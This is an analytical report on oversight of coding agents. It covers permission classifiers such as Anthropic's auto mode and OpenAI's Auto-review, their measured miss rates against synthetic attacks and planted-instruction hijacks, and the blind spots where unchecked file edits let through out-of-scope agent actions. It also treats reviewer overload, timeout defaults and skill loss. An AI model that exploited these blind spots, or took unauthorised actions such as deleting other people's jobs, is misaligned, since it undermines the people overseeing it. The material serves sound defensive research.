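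The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has opened. This makes it harder for an agent, or an attacker who has planted instructions in a web page, to manipulate the classifier into approving a command. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

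Auto mode also has what Anthropic calls hard denies, which are actions the classifier should never approve. They cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again.

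### Handing work back to the user

This fallback returns the decision to the user, whose inattention was the reason for having a classifier. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, so there is little reason to expect the user to reliably stop such commands.

Users may do better than the testers did, because prompts are now rare and a larger share of them deserve attention. If one in 1,000 checked actions is dangerous and auto mode's published rates hold, it blocks about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones out of every 10,000. About one block in six is therefore justified, compared with one prompt in 1,000 if the user had to approve every action.

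However, repeated blocks are often false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, they usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. A user who has learned this will expect the next prompt to be a false alarm too. An impatient user has another reason to approve the prompt, because doing so turns auto mode back on.

Unattended runs usually have no user to ask. Auto mode originally ended such a run at the limit, but now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

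### What the miss rates show

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had already shared some of these attacks with Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never had, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of that set, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

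In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards, and at that rate fewer than one success in 720 would be expected. The result is good evidence that the models resist such attacks, but it only weakly supports the claim that auto mode adds much protection.

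Outside researchers found far higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 maintenance tasks, many of them vague, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" on a system where other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of the actions that changed anything were file edits, which the classifier never checks. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues point out that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they made their tasks ambiguous on purpose.

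Automated checkers seem to approve out-of-scope actions largely because nobody has told them the rules. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. But 132 of the 143 such actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files. When the researchers added the missing rules, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of those actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

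Those rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so a company's own rules would be less complete. Even so, writing down what agents may touch looks more useful than switching to a stronger checker, which did not reliably help. The rules should go into permanent settings, because a limit that a user types into the conversation can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session to save space.

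OpenAI has a comparable system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. Codex works in a sandbox that restricts the files and networks it can reach, and a second agent decides whether to allow actions outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720, and Codex stopped to ask a person after only three of the seven refusals.

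Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, but it approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' test. Its miss rate therefore depends as heavily on the task as auto mode's does. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers misled it and that it never checks what an agent does inside the sandbox.

Automated review makes overload harder to notice. If agents take ten times as many actions, a checker with a constant miss rate lets through ten times as many dangerous ones, without a growing backlog that people would notice. People should therefore audit a random sample of the actions the checker approved, as well as reviewing the few it sends them.

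### When no reviewer is free

Some actions will still need human review when no reviewer is available. The agent can then wait, the software can block the action, or the agent can proceed in a way that someone can undo.

| Kind of action | Default when nobody is free | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as editing a copy of a file | Proceed, and review before the copy replaces the original | Keep the copy separate |
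| Irreversible but not urgent, such as deleting old data | Wait | Refuse, and record that time ran out |
| Outside the agent's task, such as publishing internal data | Refuse | Already refused |
| Urgent, such as stopping a faulty payment system | Take a limited, reversible step, such as pausing payments | Call a second person |

*Aegis OS* (2026) shows how an agent can work reversibly. The agent works in a copy of the user's files, and the user approves once, before the changes are applied to the real files. In 50 scripted runs of 30 steps each, this cut the number of approval prompts from 860 to 50. No people took part, so the test doesn't show whether users would review the final change properly. Each remaining prompt covers 29 earlier steps and takes longer to read. But Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which is some reason to hope that users would take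 one large decision more seriously than 17 small ones.

An action can also look more reversible than it is. Auto mode doesn't check edits to project files because version control can restore them. But in some of Ji and colleagues' tasks, those files recorded which jobs were running or which data was in storage, so editing a file had the same effect as cancelling a job or deleting data. An organisation should classify an action by its effect, whichever tool the agent uses.

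Waiting suits steps where a mistake would do much more harm than a delay. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a system for running coding agents that gives them no authority over database migrations, writes to production data, payment logic or destructive cleanup. Companies can build some of these limits into their tools. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lets them set how many people must approve a change to each part of their code, and where Claude may approve changes.

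But delay can also do harm. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a guide to automated software release, notes that manual approval conflicts with a fast release path for urgent fixes, and that pressure to release can lead reviewers to approve changes without properly checking them. Urgent actions therefore need a reviewer on call.

Refusing is the simplest default, and Claude Code uses it when the classifier returns no verdict. But it can also block many legitimate actions, which is easy to overlook. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with a stronger model, that model declined to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and each one counted as a block. Misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

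A timeout limits how long a request can wait for review. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends that unanswered requests go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. It warns that without timeouts, agents can stall indefinitely. A second reviewer helps only if that person has time. If 300 requests for irreversible actions arrive each day and reviewers can check only 240, the other 60 will time out. If 5% of those are faulty and the software approves all 60, three faulty actions a day run without review. If it refuses them, 57 sound requests a day fail, and if agents resubmit all 60, the next day's total rises to 360.

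Agents also need separate signals for review timeouts and refusals. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex reports the two separately and includes a note with timeouts that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. The agent can then try again later instead of looking for another way to do the task.

There is little evidence on which defaults work best. AWS gives advice on defaults but no test results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* traces similar advice, including a permanent requirement for human approval of irreversible actions, to one practitioner's article whose thresholds nobody measured.

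### Anti-windup rules for an organisation

In the earlier ten-day example, reviewers stayed at full strength for 20 days after the surge ended and blocked 40 sound actions. Control engineers would prevent this by changing the controller, and an organisation can do much the same with five rules.

The review system should tell managers when reviewers reach capacity. Back-calculation works because the controller receives a measure of how far its command exceeds what the actuator can deliver. Managers don't have this information about their reviewers unless somebody reports it. By day 10 of the example, managers were in effect demanding 44 blocks a day from people who could make ten. A daily notice of how many items arrived and how many of them reviewers read properly would show managers that stricter rules couldn't help. The notice should stay inside the organisation, because an attacker would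 benefit from knowing when reviewers are overwhelmed.

The organisation should also record faults that got through for lack of capacity separately from those that got through because the policy was too lax. Of the 104 faults that got through in the surge, 100 were capacity faults, because 20 arrived each day and reviewers could block at most ten. The other four got through on day 1, when reviewers had spare capacity but the rules hadn't yet tightened. The capacity faults are a reason to hire reviewers or slow the agents, and only the four from day 1 are a reason for stricter rules.

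However, letting policy faults alone determine strictness would be a mistake. In the example, pressure for stricter review would ease once policy faults fell to the tolerated two a day. Reviewers would then settle at about eight blocks a day instead of ten, and about 20 more faults would get through.

A ceiling on strictness, the cap from the original example, avoids this. Managers can tighten the rules until reviewers are at their limit, but no further demands build up after that.

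Emergency rules need an end date because they don't relax by themselves when faults fall. If the full-strength rules had expired after 14 days, they would have ended on day 15, only five days after the surge. If the surge had lasted longer, the expiry would have let through four extra faults before the rules tightened again the next day. Real managers might take longer to react, so somebody should review the situation shortly before the rules expire.

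| Rule in the ten-day example | Faults let through during the surge | Days at full strength afterwards | Sound actions blocked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 20 | 40 |
| Only policy faults affect strictness | about 124 | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling at reviewers' limit | 104 | 1 | 2 |
| Full strength expires after 14 days | 104 | 5 | 10 |

The last rule is to use different thresholds for entering and leaving overload mode. With a single threshold, a team whose workload hovered around it would keep switching modes. The team in the example could enter overload mode at its limit of ten blocks a day and leave at seven. With the ceiling in place, it would leave on day 13. The lower threshold must still be above the normal workload. This team normally blocks six actions a day, so with an exit threshold of five it would stay in overload mode permanently.

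Organisations have used parts of these rules. curl announced the end date of its July pause in advance and kept to it. In 2020 YouTube announced that it was short of reviewers and withheld most strikes for content removed without human review. Claude Code leaves some failed checks out of its count of blocks, so those failures of the checker are not counted as faults of the agent.

The two companies' counters also differ in how prone they are to windup. Claude Code counts blocks over the whole session, up to a limit of 20. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 5,000 checked actions. This does little harm, because reaching the limit triggers a prompt, after which the total restarts from zero. Codex stops after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Old refusals drop out of the 50-review count, which effectively makes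 it a leaky integrator.

The ceiling on strictness has less support. OpenAI deliberately let its automated code reviewer miss somewhat more faults, reasoning that people bypass slow or noisy tools. This supports limiting strictness in general, but not tying the limit to how busy reviewers are. For human review teams, the workload-based limit and the separate thresholds rest on analogy with machines. None of the organisations that used the other rules has published a measurement of whether those rules prevented overcorrection.

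### Clearing the backlog

After five days of overload, the lone reviewer in the first example had a backlog of 3,800 items. If new work then falls to 200 items a day and the reviewer can check 240, the backlog shrinks by 40 items a day and takes 95 working days to clear.

Reviewing the oldest items first treats everyone equally and suits work with legal deadlines. But a new item initially waits about 16 working days, so the reviewer finds out late what the agents are doing now. If the reviewer takes the newest first, new items get a review the same day, but the last of the old ones wait 95 days. This order is better if the agents may still be making the same mistakes, because the reviewer can catch them while somebody can still correct the cause.

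The organisation could also close the backlog and audit a random 300 items, which would take seven or eight days of the reviewer's spare time. If 5% of items are faulty and each check catches 80% of faults, the audit would find about 12 of the backlog's 190 faults, while a full review would find about 152. Reading the other 3,500 items would take about 117 hours and find 140 more faults, or one every 50 minutes, so it is worth doing only if finding an old fault saves more than 50 minutes of a reviewer's time. Finding an accounting error might easily save that much, while finding an untidy internal report probably wouldn't.

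Before choosing, the reviewer should pull out any items that could do serious harm and read all of them. If most of the 12 faults found in the audit come from one agent, the reviewer can read the rest of that agent's work and will find faults much faster than one every 50 minutes.

When the backlog consists of requests for approval, closing it means refusing them, because the agents haven't acted yet. People can resubmit what they still need, but if 30% of the 3,800 requests came back on the same day, that would be nearly five days' work. Inviting resubmissions over several weeks avoids another overload.

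Whichever method it uses, the organisation should record each fault under the date the agent acted, so that a batch of old faults doesn't look like a new surge. Nobody appears to have compared these methods in a team that reviews agents' work, so the choice has to be based on calculations like these.

### The danger of losing skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities needed to oversee them. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about the "irony of automation", which is that the more a machine does, the less its operators practice and the less they know about its current state, yet they must take over when something unusual happens. Auto mode's fallback fits this description, since a user who may not have followed the last 200 actions suddenly has to judge why the classifier blocked three.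 *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of automation in running computer services, also lists loss of routine practice among the established risks.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on user approval. Tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, so training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even harder. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

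Their position paper draws much of its evidence on skill loss from self-reports and from other uses of AI, including a study of essay writing. A trial with professional analysts gives more direct evidence that people defer to agents. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts work with a coding agent randomly assigned to favour one of two defensible options at each decision. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Following the agent wasn't an error, since both options were defensible. The trial also covered only one task, so it shows deference but not a decline in skill.

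One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise while its plan is changing. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. These differences make the task harder, but they don't prove that people can't learn it. English breast-screening experts stayed accurate through long sessions, though they get far more practice and feedback than most people who oversee agents.

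Others expect better tools to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations take attention to read and can make people trust an agent too much. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people given a better prompt approved less than half as many unsafe requests, which suggests that tools can still help a lot. The experiment lasted only about 20 minutes, so it can't show whether the benefit survives months of routine use.

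A third view is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training agents on approvals from inattentive people could make the agents worse.

Their argument gives less support for going back to manual approval. Someone who approves 97% of prompts gets little practice in judging them, so removing the classifier would give reviewers more prompts to approve without restoring their skill. The countermeasures they propose can be used with or without automated review. Reviewers would regularly do the underlying work without AI, rotate between tasks, and record their own decision before reading the agent's recommendation. Managers would plant known errors in agents' work and give reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that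 such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

These measures also use review capacity. Half a day a week of unaided work would cut the lone reviewer's average from 240 checks a day to 216, and 12 planted errors a day would leave 204 checks for real items. An overloaded team will be tempted to drop both measures, especially because any loss of skill may take months to appear. Unaided practice can probably wait during a two-week surge if the postponement also has an end date. The planted errors should continue, because without them managers can't tell whether reviewers are still reading what they approve.
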